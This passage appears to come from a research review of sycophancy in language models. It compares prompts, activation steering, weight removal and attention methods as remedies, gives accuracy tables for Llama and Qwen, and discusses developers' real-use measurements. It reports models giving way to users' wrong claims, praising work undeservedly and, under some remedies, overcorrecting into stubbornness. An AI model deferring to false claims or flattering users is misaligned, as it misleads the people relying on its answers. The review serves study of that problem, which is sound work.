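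Rewording a user's statement as a question is less drastic than deleting it, because the user's proposed answer can stay in the prompt for the model to check. But rewording also removes the user's confidence, which is sometimes good evidence, so it may weaken a valid correction. It is also harder to do after the model has answered. If the user only objects that the answer is wrong, removing the objection leaves nothing to prompt the model to recheck it.

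### Instructions, steering and attention

Telling a model not to be sycophantic is easy, but the results are erratic. *FIGS* found that such instructions also reduced deserved validation. In *SWAY* (2026), a plain instruction had no effect on some models or backfired. Asking models to reason about counterfactual versions of the question brought sycophancy close to zero in most cases, but Claude Haiku overcorrected.

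*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports similar overcorrection in GPT-4.1 when models judged disputes between the user and another party. Most instructions slightly reduced GPT-4.1's bias towards the user, but telling it not to be sycophantic made it favour the other party. Qwen2.5-7B strongly favoured the user under every instruction tried.

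Instructions can also fail with images. When Zhao and colleagues gave models more detailed guidance on the leading questions from POPE, CogVLM2's accuracy fell from 57.0% to 36.1%, while InternVL-1.5's rose from 59.0% to 65.9%.

The study of in-context updating by Shapira and colleagues gives the most detailed comparison. They tested two system prompts, one encouraging the model to reflect and the other to be assertive, as well as activation steering, which changes a model's internal activations in a chosen direction while it answers. The table compares these methods with their removal of 1,000 weights. The first two rows for each model show how often it gave way to the user, and the other two show its accuracy on tests of general knowledge.

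| Model | Measure | No remedy | Reflective prompt | Assertive prompt | Steering | Weights removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Gave way, no argument | 57.4% | 21.8% | 43.2% | 55.0% | 37.5% |
| | Gave way, user gave an argument | 89.7% | 79.2% | 89.5% | 85.3% | 55.4% |
| | MMLU accuracy | 57.0% | 35.9% | 54.6% | 45.0% | 57.7% |
| | TriviaQA accuracy | 62.4% | 37.2% | 53.6% | 21.6% | 61.6% |
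| Qwen2.5 7B | Gave way, no argument | 51.3% | 48.3% | 43.6% | 50.3% | 29.4% |
| | Gave way, user gave an argument | 72.1% | 70.1% | 75.0% | 66.4% | 45.5% |
| | MMLU accuracy | 67.9% | 57.7% | 52.4% | 66.1% | 64.3% |
| | TriviaQA accuracy | 39.6% | 22.4% | 20.4% | 36.2% | 40.2% |

The reflective prompt worked best on Llama when the user offered no argument, but it lowered the model's score by 21 points on MMLU and 25 on TriviaQA. It barely reduced Qwen's sycophancy and still made the model much less accurate. Steering achieved little in either model and severely damaged Llama's recall of facts. Neither the prompts nor steering helped much when the user gave an argument for the wrong answer.

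Prompts and steering that reduced deference to users also made models less responsive to reliable sources. Shapira and colleagues tested each remedy with both correct and incorrect suggestions, measuring how much it reduced a model's tendency to adopt the user's position and a reliable source's position. The two reductions had a correlation of 0.87 in commercial models and 0.90 in open ones. Removing weights preserved general knowledge much better but had the same drawback.

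The reflective prompt also reduced how often Llama gave positive feedback on users' work, from 49% to 25%, while removing weights did not. None of the methods consistently reduced social sycophancy when users asked for advice.

Li and colleagues' method of increasing attention to image tokens has a similar drawback. In LLaVA-1.5's upper layers, it lowered d′ from 0.6 to 0.1. When the user's hint did not supply the answer, the correction rate rose from 3.0% to 10.3% in LLaVA and from 2.7% to 15.2% in InstructBLIP, but fell from 11.2% to 2.8% in BLIP-2. The method may therefore make some models re-examine their answers slightly more often, but it does not make them better at judging the user's claims.

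### What developers measure

OpenAI promised release tests after the GPT-4o update of April 2025, and developers have also changed the reward itself. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) cites a document that covers both the withdrawal of that update and a reward signal aimed at sycophancy in post-training.

In *How people ask Claude for personal guidance*, Anthropic reported how often Claude was sycophantic in real conversations. An automatic classifier checked whether Claude was willing to push back, maintained its positions when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly. It flagged sycophantic behaviour in 9% of conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

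These figures are useful because they come from ordinary use, but they are not comparable with the sycophancy rates from experiments. They cover requests for personal guidance, where many claims have no checkable answer. The criteria include whether Claude maintains its position, but not specifically whether it accepts a valid correction, so a model that had become too stubborn could look like an improvement.

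The figures that Willison quotes include neither a correction rate nor a separate result for images. It is unclear whether Anthropic, OpenAI and other leading developers measure these internally. Basta and colleagues tested GPT-6 Luna in text with both true and false user claims, which shows that outside researchers can run such tests on current commercial models. The same design would work for images if the user made true and false objections to the model's description of a picture.
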